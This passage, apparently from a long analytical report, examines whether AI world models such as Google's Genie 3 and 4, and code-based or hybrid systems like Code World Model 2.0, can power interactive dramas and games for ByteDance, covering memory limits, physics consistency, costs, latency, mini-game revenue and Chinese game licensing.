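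Ordinary software can help by keeping a written list of important facts, such as "the friend promised to keep the secret" or "the mother's dress has a wine stain". The program could give the relevant lines to the models before each new scene. Storing the list is easy, but deciding what belongs on it is harder, because "I'll call you tomorrow" may be a promise that matters in episode 40 or just a way to end a conversation.

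The setting has to stay the same too. HiDream-O1-World, which the Chinese company HiDream.ai released in August 2026, stores information about a scene's three-dimensional layout and adjusts itself while it runs to stay consistent with that layout. The company's planned uses for it include interactive film games. ifeng's *国产交互式世界模型上新，文本、图片一键生成3D世界* (2026) reported that the model came first in the navigation ranking of WBench, a test of interactive world models, with 88 points for consistency.

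That ranking mainly measures how well a model follows camera movements while keeping the scene intact. WBench as a whole averages fewer than four rounds of interaction per case, according to ifeng's totals. The result is a good sign that the tables would still be there when the camera turned back, but weaker evidence that the wine would still be on the tablecloth after ten decisions.

### Who should decide what happens

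Even if all these parts worked, viewers might not want the result. Giving viewers control can spoil a surprise, as with the cliffhanger at the wedding, and 娱乐硬糖 argued that audiences lack good stories rather than new technology.

People can enjoy losing control in a game. In *Empty Box*, a recent independent game that became popular among Chinese women, one of the love interests can stop the player from saving or reloading, so the player can no longer go back and choose someone else. Taking away that choice shows the character's possessiveness in a frightening and memorable way.

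There is also evidence that some people want more freedom, though they may be unusual. In AI text games, a player who dislikes options A to D can write an option E, and the story continues from there. Enough people enjoy this that others make a little money selling prompts for such games.

The best reply to the argument for surprise is that an author can fix the key events and leave the rest open. This keeps the branch-and-bottleneck structure but generates the branches instead of filming them. For example, the author could decide that the groom's mother will learn the truth in front of everyone. The fan's actions could affect who tells her, which guests take the waitress's side, and whether the waitress throws the family out or lets them finish dinner.

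This design keeps the surprise, but fans still have to be able to change the story. If every attempt fails, they will make the same complaint that viewers made about Douyin's first interactive dramas. The ending is a good place to give them some freedom, because there is no later episode to spoil. Some may want the waitress to run her hotel alone, and others to have her marry the manager.

But a studio can also make two endings in advance. *Road to Empress* satisfies different tastes this way, and its writers could polish every version. Real-time generation therefore seems more useful for conversation than for plot.

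Generated dramas would still need writers, as 字母榜 argued about generated worlds in general. But the writers would spend more time on characters' motives and secrets and less on exact lines.

ByteDance could test much of this before it pays for real-time video. It could give a random half of *Zero Archive*'s new viewers the interactive version and the other half the ordinary one, then compare how many finish. That would separate the appeal of the choices from the appeal of the story and the effect of Douyin's promotion. It could also let fans talk to the waitress in Doubao by voice only. If few of them came back for a second conversation, adding her face would probably not justify the cost.

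## Generated worlds as games: Google's Genie

The writer of a drama can steer the story away from things the model handles badly, but game players tend to go looking for them. They open every drawer, walk into walls and try keys in the wrong doors, because finding out what a world allows is part of the fun. The best-documented generated worlds that players can test this way are from Genie, a series of world models by Google DeepMind. ByteDance's developers have reportedly been measuring their work against the 2025 version, Genie 3.

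### From a preview to a subscription

Google DeepMind previewed Genie 3 in August 2025. The user describes a world and a character in text, then moves around in the generated world. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* lists 720p resolution and 20 to 24 frames per second. Bloomberg's story about ByteDance gives 20 frames per second, the bottom of that range, as one might expect from a team trying to match Genie 3.

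In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher explained that Genie simulates everything itself, including how light reflects off a wooden floor and how a ball rolls when the user bumps into it. The model does not run on a conventional game engine.

On 29 January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, a web app, to US adults who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan. Users could preview a world as a still image, choose a first-person or third-person view, and then walk, ride, fly or drive through it. Rivas, Breece and Chambers explained in *Project Genie* (2026) that each world lasted 60 seconds and that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond. The app also lacked the text commands for changing a running world that Google had announced the previous August.

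At the 2026 Game Developers Conference, Google attributed such short sessions to limits on memory. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* reported that these limits make the worlds lose consistency after about a minute, up from a few seconds in earlier prototypes. TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* put the limit for the same model at a few minutes. Both may be right, because Google DeepMind says a Genie 3 world stays largely consistent for several minutes, but the model can recall specific changes the user made for only up to a minute.

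Google followed with Genie 4 on 27 October, introducing it as a simulator with sound, better physics and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Trusted testers got it first, and AI Ultra subscribers got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

| | Genie 3, August 2025 | Project Genie, January 2026 | Genie 4, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
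| **How long it lasts** | A few minutes, with changes recalled for up to one | 60 seconds | Scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes |
| **Changes by text while running** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Sound** | No | No | Yes |

The November update also improved the older model. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reported that Genie 3 sessions now last three minutes and that users can trigger events while they explore. Project Genie also gained a gallery for sharing worlds and a conversational agent that helps people create them.

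### A storm, a butler and a second model

A player exploring an old country house in Genie 4, for example, steers with ordinary controls and can type a request at any time. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) lists changing the weather, moving the camera and adding people or objects among the possible requests. If the player asks for a storm, the model should also generate its sound without a separate request. Characters can talk to each other and react to what happens around them, so a butler in the house might react to the thunder.

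A request such as "the butler discovers a burglary" is harder, because it involves several events in the right order. For these, Genie 4 works with Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, in roughly the following way:

1. Gemini splits the goal into steps. The butler enters the study, notices the broken window and calls for help.
2. Genie generates the first step while Gemini watches the frames.
3. Gemini checks whether the step has happened. If the butler has walked straight past the window, it can try again before moving on.
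4. If the player interferes, perhaps by locking the butler in the pantry, Gemini changes the remaining steps.

In a conventional game, a designer would have to think of the pantry and script the burglary in advance. In Genie 4, the player can invent both during play, which is an advance on Genie 3 and probably the most useful part of Genie 4 for games. It also gives the system a crude version of the game master who, in a tabletop role-playing game, decides what happens when players do something unexpected.

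But Gemini, as game master, has to work from pictures. If the butler opens a letter with their back to the camera, Gemini has to infer whether the letter is open. A conventional program would already have this information, because its own code would have opened the letter.

### Two castles and a helmet

Google calls Genie 4 an early, experimental model. The newsletter article *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the limits that Google acknowledges. They include complex interactions, spatial accuracy and drift, which can also occur as the user moves around.

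The article also reported errors that viewers on the forum Hacker News had spotted in Google's launch footage. A second castle appeared as the camera moved during a flight with a dragon. A castle tower changed from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40. In a motorcycle scene, a rider who started without a helmet seemed to acquire one, although Google had specified in its published prompt that he wasn't wearing one.

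These observations come from a few people, and nobody has counted how often such errors happen. Companies usually pick their better results for a launch, so ordinary users probably see more errors. The tower changed within about 11 seconds of footage, far less than two minutes, but Google had shortened its demonstration sequences, so more time may have passed in the generated world.

An extra castle needn't ruin a sightseeing flight. It would ruin a race in which the castle marks the finish.

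Errors in physics cause a similar problem. Gangwar reported that Genie 4 can simulate aerodynamics and collisions, and Popular AI agreed that the collisions and falling objects in the demonstrations looked plausible. But a game of skill also needs the same action to have the same result every time.

Take a character who runs at 6 metres per second and jumps with an upward speed of 4 metres per second. On level ground, the length of the jump is

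**distance = 2 × running speed × upward speed ÷ gravity.**

With ordinary gravity of 9.81 m/s², the jump is 4.9 metres long, enough to clear a gap of 4.7. If a model generates motion with gravity 10% too strong on one attempt and 10% too weak on the next, the jumps are 4.4 and 5.4 metres. Both would look fine on video, but a player who pressed the same buttons each time would fall into the gap on the first attempt and clear it on the second, and so could not get better at the game.

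Spatial accuracy matters most when a world copies a real place. At its I/O conference, Google announced an extension of Genie that uses real locations from Street View, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two of the people behind Genie. Google DeepMind had already warned that Genie 3 couldn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. A treasure hunt through a player's own neighbourhood would make a good game, but a clue about the fourth house on the left would fail if the model generated only three houses.

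### A key in the third drawer

Back in the country house, the player finds a brass key, puts it in the third drawer of the desk in the study, shuts the drawer and spends ten minutes in the garden. When the player returns, the key should still be there, and it should open only the cellar door.

A conventional game needs two short records to store the fact that a brass key in the third drawer opens the cellar. One gives the key's location, and the other links the key to the cellar lock. Both stay the same however long the player is away.

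If a player puts a key in a drawer and opens the drawer ten minutes later, Genie has to generate the inside of the drawer as the next picture in a video. At Genie 3's speed, the model would have produced between 12,000 and 14,400 frames since the key went in. Ten minutes is also five times the limit reported for Genie 4.

The contents of a closed drawer are harder for a model to keep track of than most out-of-view objects. A player can check on a red car parked outside by looking out of the window, but a desk looks the same whether or not there is a key in its drawer, so the view of the desk gives the model no information about the key.

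A model that stores earlier views could look up what the drawer contained, but it has to pick the right view. The drawer was empty before the player hid the key, contained the key afterwards, and should be empty again once the player takes the key out. All three views show the same open drawer from the same angle, so the model needs to track the order of events as well as the layout of the room.

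In films and games, a door usually opens when someone turns a key in the lock. A model that generates the most likely continuation of a video may therefore let the same key open the pantry, the attic and the cellar. Each scene would look convincing, but the player would no longer have to work out which door the key fits.

Mistakes can also become permanent, as they do when a world drifts. If the drawer that should hold the key appears empty once, later frames will keep it empty. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) argued that a generated world has no separate truth to check it against. The argument was about Genie 3. Gemini now partly checks Genie 4, but it can only catch a missing key if it has some record that the key should be there.

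Small error rates add up quickly in a game. If a model gets each fact right with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* facts right is *pⁿ*. The key puzzle has four facts: the key is in the drawer, it doesn't open the pantry, it doesn't open the attic, and it does open the cellar. If the model gets each fact right 95% of the time, the whole puzzle works 81% of the time. A small adventure with 20 such facts works only 36% of the time. For that adventure to work 99% of the time, the model would have to get each fact right 99.95% of the time.

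Popular AI proposed a test in which someone puts an object behind a wall, moves away, then returns to check it, over many runs. A few good clips are very little evidence that a game would work. To be 95% confident that the object goes missing less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 runs in a row without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 50 hours.

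### Could Gemini look after the key?

Gemini already monitors the scene, so it could in principle store notes such as "brass key in third drawer" and "brass key fits cellar only". When the player opened the drawer, Gemini would instruct Genie to show a key. This use is speculative, since Google describes Gemini as carrying out events that the user asks for, not as enforcing a game's rules.

It would work better for the drawer than for the doors. If the key appears half a second late, the player may not notice, or may think it was hidden in the shadows. But if Gemini took one second to recognise that the player was trying the pantry door and send a correction, Genie, running at 24 frames per second, would already have generated 24 frames of an opening door, and the player would have seen the jam on the shelves.

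Gemini would have to act earlier, by sending Genie the pantry's locked status as soon as the player walks towards the door. That is feasible with three doors but much harder with 40 doors, several keys and a player who runs.

Popular AI described a Google experiment that combines Genie 4 with a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, to show a humanoid robot playing checkers. The rules of checkers are exact, and a piece that vanished would spoil the game. It is unclear how much of the board Gemini tracks and how reliably Genie draws the moves, but a full game without an illegal move would be better evidence that generated worlds can work as games than more scenes of castles.

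### What the house lacks as a game

Even a perfect key would only make the house a reliable place. A game usually also has an aim, rules, and ways to keep score and to stop and continue later. Many games have several players.

| A game needs | In the country house | What Google has described |
|---|---|---|
| **A goal** | Reach the cellar before midnight | Genie 3 has no information about what a player is trying to do |
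| **Rules** | The brass key opens only the cellar | The model simulates everything, with no game engine |
| **A score** | Ten points for each room found | Genie 3 often writes legible text only if the words were in the original description |
| **Saving** | Stop tonight and continue tomorrow | Users can download a video or build on a world's prompt |
| **Several players** | One takes the key while another watches | Modelling several independent agents in one world is an open research problem |

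Goals are the easiest to add. Google DeepMind gave SIMA, its AI agent that plays in virtual worlds, tasks to complete inside Genie 3. Genie only generated the results of SIMA's movements. A designer or a separate program could give a human player a goal in the same way, as long as something can detect when the player has reached it.

An app can also keep score outside the model. It should display the score over the video, because a number drawn by Genie might change from 40 to 48 or become unreadable. The app would still need to detect each new room from the images, so it might award ten points twice for the same corridor if the model changed how it looked while the player was away.

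To save the game properly, Google would have to store the model's own memory of the session or a written record of the important facts. The player could upload a screenshot of the study as the starting image for a new world, and the desk, the curtains and the storm outside would all look right. But the key would be lost, because the screenshot shows only the closed drawer it is in. Restarting from the prompt is worse, since it produces a similar house in which none of the evening's events have happened.

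With two players, the model has to generate two videos that are consistent with each other. If Ana takes the key from a drawer while Ben watches from the doorway, Ben's video must show her taking it at the same moment, from his angle. If each video continued only from its own past frames, both players could end up holding the only key. ByteDance would face this problem in any game that friends play together, and many people want such games on their phones.

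### What the benchmarks measure

Three of the 2026 tests mentioned earlier are useful for checking launch footage, but each covers only part of what the key puzzle requires.

| Test | Result | What it means for the key |
|---|---|---|
| **WBench** (navigation) | HiDream-O1-World led, with 88 points for consistency | The desk would probably still be in the study |
| ***WorldRoamBench*** (memory) | Average score fell from 65 to 41 in long sessions | The drawer's contents are at risk after a long walk |
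| **Apple-π** (physics) | The best model scored 0.473 | Expect trouble when the key turns or falls |

WBench is the most encouraging of the three, but its cases average fewer than four rounds of interaction. The puzzle with the key takes at least ten: the player opens the drawer, puts the key in, closes the drawer, leaves, returns, opens the drawer again, takes the key and tries three doors. A model could do very well over four rounds and still fail at the sixth, when the player reopens the drawer.

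The Apple-π result is the most worrying, because a model that relies on surface patterns will tend to show what usually happens when a key is tried in a lock. It is weaker evidence about Genie 4, which came out three months after the Singapore researchers reported it. The HiDream ranking, from August, also predates Genie 4. Popular AI noted that Google's launch examples included no reproducible physics benchmark, so it is hard to say how far Genie 4 has improved on these scores.

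A better test for games would measure whether the same action gives the same result. For example, the jump over the gap could be repeated 100 times with identical button presses. A model with slightly wrong gravity would score well if the error was always the same, and it should, because players adapt to strange physics. Many good games let characters jump three times their own height.

### Why the share prices fell

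On 30 January 2026, the day after Project Genie opened, shares in several games companies fell sharply, including Unity, which sells a widely used game engine. Investors seem to have worried that if anyone can create a world by typing a sentence, fewer people will need an engine or pay for the games studios build with one.

Game developers had good reason to find this premature, because a playable world that lasted 60 seconds and responded slowly was little competition for a game that people play for 100 hours. TweakTown told investors not to worry, since the worlds broke down within minutes. It also reported that Google presented Genie 3 as a way to help developers come up with ideas, so people would still have to make the actual games.

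That was sound advice in the short run, but limited duration is a weak reason to stay calm because it keeps improving. Genie 3 sessions tripled in length in ten months, and the reported limit on consistency doubled from one minute to two in about 15 months. If that limit kept doubling at the same rate, Genie would reach the ten minutes needed for the key in the summer of 2029. This estimate rests on only two data points, and progress could easily be much faster.

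The lack of rules is a better reason. Even if a generated world stayed consistent for ten hours, someone would still have to decide which door the key opens, and the game would need a reliable way to enforce that decision. Engines such as Unity already provide that. Longer sessions alone would therefore threaten these engines less than the fall in share prices implied.

### Twenty houses before lunch

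Generated worlds are already good enough for some of the work done before a game is built. Suppose a designer wants to know whether the country house would be more frightening from a child's height. In Project Genie, the designer could describe it, walk around for three minutes and try again with lower ceilings. At nine minutes per attempt, including the writing, the designer could try 20 houses in three hours. Building even one by hand, with furniture and lighting, could take days.

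The designer would learn about mood, scale and how it feels to move through the rooms, but wouldn't learn from these attempts whether the key puzzle is too hard, because the puzzle doesn't work yet. Since the designer can take away only a video, a team would have to rebuild the chosen house in a game engine.

A more ambitious reply to the critics is that generated worlds suit a new kind of play, closer to children's make-believe than to chess. A player who types in a storm, a butler and a burglary is doing something similar to a child who says the sofa is a ship and then turns it into a dragon. This seems a fair description of what Genie 4 is good at, but 字母榜's point about endless worlds also applies, and without a goal many people will look around for a few minutes and leave.

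A few minutes of play may be enough on Douyin. Someone could come across a generated house between two videos, have one minute to find a key in plain sight, and then swipe on. The game would fit within Genie 3's memory, and nobody would need to save it. At the earlier price of 36 yuan an hour, a minute of play would cost 0.6 yuan, so ByteDance would need cheaper computing or paying players.

Google may not be the company that develops generated worlds into games. Genie's researchers told heise online that they were thinking mainly of robotics and simulating disasters. ByteDance's October demonstration already looked better suited to play than to training robots.

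### Tencent's and Alibaba's worlds

ByteDance also has a rival in Tencent, China's largest games company, which has worked on two kinds of world model. Hunyuan-GameCraft, from August 2025, generates video in response to keyboard and mouse input, as Genie does, and was trained on more than a million recordings of big-budget games. HunyuanWorld 1.0, from July 2025, turns text or a picture into a 3D scene that developers can export to a game engine.

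Exporting the scene solves part of the key problem. The desk now has a fixed position, so it will still be in the study tomorrow, and two players can look at it from different sides. A developer still has to make the drawer open and write the rule for the cellar door. The scene is also less flexible than Genie's, because a player can't start a burglary by typing a prompt unless someone has built a system for that.

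Alibaba's ReWorld can recreate its starting view after about a minute away. Genie 3 can retain a user's changes for about as long, but recreating a view is easier than retaining changes. ReWorld might restore the study with every book in place but have no information about what is inside the drawer when the player opens it.

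## Games built on code: ByteDance's studios, mini-games and hybrid systems

Conventional games use code to apply their rules reliably, and ByteDance spent years building and buying studios that make such games. It has since closed or agreed to sell most of those studios. The growing part of its games business is mini-games inside Douyin and its other apps.

### What is left of ByteDance's games business

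ByteDance bought a Shanghai games company and set up a studio called 101 and a games arm called Nuverse (朝夕光年). In 2021 Nuverse bought Moonton, which makes the mobile battle game *Mobile Legends: Bang Bang*, at a valuation of about $4 billion. ByteDance began cutting back on games in 2022, according to 正见TrueView's *抖音小游戏奇袭微信* (2026). It closed the 101 studio, and in 2023 Nuverse shut down most of its large in-house projects, keeping only a few experimental ones.

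ByteDance also agreed in March 2026 to sell Moonton to Savvy Games Group, a Saudi company, for more than $6 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Arabia’s Savvy Games Gets Nod to Buy ByteDance’s Gaming Unit*. China's market regulator finished its antitrust review on 29 October and approved the sale without conditions. TechNode's *ByteDance’s sale of Moonton to Saudi Arabia’s Savvy clears Chinese antitrust review* (2026) called the approval one of the regulatory steps towards closing. The buyer and seller still had to meet other agreed conditions, as 杨 (2026) noted in *字节跳动出售沐瞳科技获市场监管总局批准，交易价格超 60 亿美元*.

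ByteDance made a profit on Moonton, but 象先志's *字节阿里，都“退游”了* (2026) put the return at only about 8% a year and pointed out that the studio's value still rests on *Mobile Legends*, which was a hit before the acquisition. 正见TrueView argued that ByteDance's traffic can make a good game bigger but can hardly create one. A world model wouldn't obviously change that, because it makes scenery cheaper to produce but someone still has to design the game.

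Mini-games suit ByteDance better. 杨 (2026) reported in *QuestMobile 2026手机游戏行业半年报告* that Douyin's mini-games had 85 million monthly users in May 2026, compared with 654 million for those on Tencent's WeChat. 正见TrueView put Douyin's share of the mini-game market at almost 30%, which is more than these user numbers suggest, perhaps because Douyin's players spend more or because QuestMobile counted only games played in Douyin itself.

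The same games also run in several other ByteDance apps, including Hongguo, Fanqie Novel and the news app Toutiao. Since the second quarter of 2026, Hongguo viewers have been able to swipe from a drama to a games page, play without leaving the app and earn reward coins for playing, according to 刺猬公社's *中国小游戏的中场战事* (2026).

China's mini-games brought in 53.5 billion yuan in 2025, up from less than 3 billion in 2021. They made another 31.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *小游戏变脸* (刘, 2026). That is about 17% of the 188.45 billion yuan that *报告显示上半年中国游戏出海与小程序游戏表现亮眼* (杨, 2026) reported for the whole Chinese games market.

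It is less clear how much of this money developers keep, because the terms mentioned earlier date from Douyin's first in-app games. These figures also cover only China, so they are no guide to mini-games on TikTok.

### Thirteen minutes a month

Mini-games are the most plausible place for a world model among these businesses. *Mobile Legends* has to apply the same exact rules to all ten players in a match, and its developer, Moonton, will soon have a new owner. Mini-games are short, and their players already use ByteDance's apps.

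Mini-games earn too little per player to pay for individual streams. If 31.7 billion yuan over six months came from at least 654 million people, each brought in at most about 8 yuan a month. At the price of 36 yuan an hour used earlier, 8 yuan buys 13 minutes of an individual stream. WeChat's mini-game players average almost 24 minutes a day, so a streamed game would use up a player's monthly revenue on the first day. Even if Douyin's 85 million users account for 30% of the revenue, each brings in about 19 yuan a month, enough for half an hour of streaming.

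A generated world might make more sense as an advert. 刘 reported that almost 70% of new mini-game players come from paid promotion, and that the cost of advertising in some categories has risen by more than 400%. A one-minute playable scene would cost 0.6 yuan per person. If one person in 20 then started playing the real game, each new player would cost 12 yuan in generated video, which could be worthwhile for a game that earns well. But the scene would have to resemble the game, or new players would soon leave.

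### A racing game from one sentence

AI can also generate a game by writing its code. Owners of Pico's new headset can make a 3D mini-game, app, model or scene with one sentence, 智东西 reported. Li Xiaokai, the head of Pico, said the company had worked with ByteDance's Seed division on "vibe coding" for 3D content, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes it. Developers also get PICO CLI, a tool that builds lightweight spatial apps from plain-language instructions, according to Lignel.

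Li's description suggests that the result is an ordinary program, which the headset's pocket computer could run. Suppose an owner asks for a race around a walled town, with a five-second penalty for hitting a wall. A system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a list of parts, such as a car, a track, walls, a timer and a penalty.
2. It writes code for each part, and finds or generates the 3D models.
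3. The computer runs the code many times a second. Each time, it reads the controls, moves the car, checks for collisions and draws the scene.
4. If the owner says that the car feels too light, the language model edits the code.

The language model does not run while the owner is driving, so an hour of play costs ByteDance almost nothing, and the headset can draw a new image for each eye without waiting for a data centre.

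AI-written code can still be wrong. If a program updates 90 times a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) moves 22 centimetres between updates. If the program checks only whether the centre of the car is inside a wall, the car can pass through a fence 10 centimetres thick. But the owner can describe the fault, and the language model can change the code to check the car's whole path, which, if done correctly, will make the fence stop every car.

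The bigger weakness is that nothing happens unless the code provides for it. If the program has no rule for breaking bricks, the car will stop against a garden wall without damaging it. The town will also look only as good as its 3D models and lighting, and people may not expect much from a game made from one sentence.

### Code that drives and a model that paints

Code World Model 2.0, which Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University released in November 2026, combines the two approaches. According to 凤凰网's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026), code keeps track of the objects, their movements and the camera. For each frame, it produces a rough picture called a proxy, in which a car may be just a box. A video model called Invoker-Render then generates the finished picture, using a reference image and a text description for the car's appearance.

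Invoker-Render accepts five kinds of proxy, from flat maps that label each part of the scene to boxes with skeletons inside. A box is enough for a car on a road, but a fight needs skeletons to show how arms and legs move. When the proxy is simple, the model fills in details such as a walker's swinging arms. The researchers trained it on about 200 hours of video matched with proxies, about 150 of which they recorded themselves.

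ByteDance already has something close to half of this system, since Seedance 2.5 can work from a drama studio's clay renders. A proxy does the same job as those renders, but it arrives during play.

The rules come from a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. *Code World Model* (2026), the August paper that introduced the approach, presented preliminary evidence that the agent can change how a world works by revising its code. The agent doesn't have to run for every frame. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that once the agent has written the rules, the program applies them without it. If a player asked for a ramp halfway through a race, the agent could write the code for one and then stop running again.

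### Half an hour on the track

In one demonstration, someone used a gamepad to steer the simple car in the proxy, and the white car in the finished picture turned with it. Another demonstration ran for 30 minutes without a cut or a reset, and the car, road and lighting stayed much the same.

That is 15 times the two minutes reported for Genie 4, but the systems had different tasks. Genie has to keep the whole world consistent, whereas Invoker-Render received the positions of the road and the car for every frame and only had to keep their appearance the same. The result is good evidence for dividing the work this way, but weaker evidence that the video model has a better memory.

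The training method, called ProForcing, has three stages:

- The model first learns to continue from real video, then from video with small errors added.
- It learns to produce each block of video in four passes. A discriminator, like the one in ByteDance's 2025 method, helps to keep the details sharp.
- It practises on long videos that it has generated itself.

ProForcing therefore uses both of the remedies for drift that ByteDance's 2025 researchers and the Helios team had disagreed about.

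The researchers also compared Invoker-Render with three recent models on 140 test sequences. An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, preferred Invoker-Render in 62.9% of comparisons with the strongest rival and 92.9% with the weakest. In the rivals' videos, a deer lost its antlers and a red sports car faded to beige. These tests measured how well the models rendered video, not whether the race was enjoyable or easy to control.

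### A crash that arrives late

Invoker-Render has 33 billion parameters and takes in proxies at a published rate of 24 frames per second. Local Model Watch's *「invoker-render-1.0」33Bの因果的ストリーミングDiT動画生成モデル* (2026) explains that this is the video's playback speed, not the speed at which the model generates it.

The best clue to Code World Model 2.0's real speed comes from a related system, Streaming Code World Model. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) reports that this system takes 5.1 seconds to generate 17 frames on one Nvidia H200 chip. Those frames last 0.71 seconds, so one chip is about seven times too slow. Code World Model 2.0 comes with software for an eight-chip server. Eight chips sharing the same work perfectly would need 0.64 seconds, which is just fast enough. The new software also does less work per block, so real-time play is plausible.

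The delay could still be a problem. If the model needs the proxies for a whole block of 17 frames before it starts, the system must first record 0.71 seconds of driving and then spend perhaps 0.64 seconds generating the video. The player would see everything about 1.35 seconds late. At 72 km/h, the car would travel 27 metres in that time, so a player who saw a wall 20 metres ahead would already have hit it. For a racing game, this delay matters more than whether the model can run for half an hour. The developers could shorten the blocks, and a slow exploration game would suffer much less.

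### Where each design keeps the dent

Suppose the player drives the white car into a brick wall at the edge of the town. The wall breaks, the bonnet crumples, and the player gets the five-second penalty. The player then drives a 90-second lap and passes the wall again.

In a world model that generates every frame, the calculation is roughly

**next picture = G(earlier pictures, player's action).**

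The crash exists only in the video and in whatever memory the model builds from it, though it may look superb, with bricks flying in ways that nobody planned. If the camera follows the car from behind, the crumpled bonnet is out of view immediately, and a lap later the wall may be whole again. A separate program would also have to recognise the crash in the video before it could add the penalty.

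In a game made of code, the calculation is

**new state = f(old state, player's action).**

When the car overlaps the wall, the program sets the car's speed to zero, marks the bonnet as damaged and the wall as broken, and adds five seconds. The program draws each picture from these few values, which stay the same after one lap or 100.

A hybrid system uses the same rule for the state, then paints the picture separately:

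**picture = R(earlier pictures, proxies, reference image, text).**

*AgentGarten* (2026) sets out this division mathematically and points out that the rule for the new state doesn't use the pictures, so painting errors can't build up in the state. If the model paints the wall whole again, the program still has it marked as broken. The program could also replay the crash from another angle without changing what happened.

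*Matrix-Game 4.0* describes a similar game, a time trial in which a coding agent wrote the checkpoints and collision penalties. The game's engine applies the penalties, and a video model generates the video of the race.

The dent is harder to handle than the penalty. If the proxy shows the car as a plain box, neither it nor the reference image includes the dent. The fixed reference that kept the car looking the same for 30 minutes could then make the bonnet appear undamaged again. To keep the dent visible, the code would have to send a more detailed shape or switch to a picture of the damaged car. The long demonstration tested whether things stay the same, but a game also needs them to change.

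The generated picture can also fail to match the code. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), which uses code to guide video models, reports remaining problems with natural movement, stable transitions and keeping to the scene's settings. A player might get a penalty for hitting a wall that the car appears to have missed, and would reasonably call that unfair.

*PlayGen2* (2026) keeps an explicit 3D record of the world, but a trained model updates it, rather than code. Such a system might break the wall without a written rule and still keep the gap in its record. The penalty would be safer in code, because a trained model may not apply it the same way every time.

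### Which design suits which game

The table assumes 36 yuan per chip-hour, one chip for a frame-by-frame world model and eight for a hybrid.

| | Frame by frame | Code on the device | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record of the crash** | Earlier pictures and the model's memory | Values in the program | Values in the program, with some visible damage only in the pictures |
| **Rules** | The model generates a likely result | The program applies them exactly | The program applies them exactly, but the picture may not match |
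| **Cost per hour of play** | 36 yuan | Almost nothing once the game exists | 288 yuan |
| **Saving** | Needs the model's memory or written notes | A small file | A small file and the reference images |
| **Four players** | Four videos that have to agree | One shared state, which each device draws | One shared state and four generated videos |
| **Visual freedom** | Almost anything the model can generate | What the 3D models and effects allow | Almost anything that fits the proxy |
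| **Correcting a mistake** | Change the prompt or retrain the model | Edit the code | Edit the code for rules, or the references for pictures |

Code is the best choice for most mini-games because it is cheaper, fairer and easier to fix, and many popular ones look simple anyway. A hybrid race between four friends would cost 1,152 yuan an hour, more than any mini-game could recover.

A hybrid makes more sense in a live room. The cost of one host's race would be spread across many viewers, and the code could keep an exact count of any obstacles they paid for, though the delay would still bother the host.

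Generating every frame lets players do things no programmer prepared for, which is the best argument for it, and the cost may fall quickly. In September, Ant Group's robotics company released LingBot-World 2.0 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter world model that runs in real time on one consumer graphics card, as 杨 (2026) reported in *蚂蚁灵波开源三款 LingBot-World 2.0 世界模型*. On a player's own computer, such a model would cost ByteDance nothing per hour. But most of Douyin's players use phones, and a cheaper model would not necessarily apply a game's rules any better.

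### Licensing a game that changes

Publishing a game in China normally requires an approval number (版号) from the National Press and Publication Administration. A licensed publisher submits the game, and officials check its content before release. In practice, mini-games that sell items need a number, but platforms have generally let those that earn money only from adverts run without one.

The regulator approved 917 domestic games in the first half of 2026, about five a day, according to 杨's report on the QuestMobile figures. That was up 21.1% from a year earlier. If each of the 5,000 people who could buy the Pico headset at its launch price made one mini-game, they would produce more than five times as many games as the regulator approved in those six months.

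A game that someone makes for private use may not count as published. It is harder to say how the approval process applies when a company sells access to a game whose content a model generates during play, and no regulator is known to have explained this.

Existing rules offer only partial guidance. Under a 2016 notice on mobile games, an update counts as a new work if it clearly changes things such as the story, maps or characters and the company promotes it under a changed name. A town that a model generates for one player would change the map but not the name, so it might not need a new number. But officials wrote that rule for updates that a studio finishes and releases, and they could easily decide it doesn't apply here.

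The design would affect what officials could review. With a finished code game, they can play the version that the public will get. With a hybrid, they could approve the track, the rules and the reference images, and require a filter for the generated pictures. With a world generated frame by frame, they could approve little beforehand beyond the model, its filters and a list of banned requests.

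ByteDance could try to avoid the question by offering generated games free with adverts, as many mini-game developers do. That might work for games that Pico's owners make from code, but it would be much harder for a streamed world because adverts are unlikely to cover the cost of streaming it.
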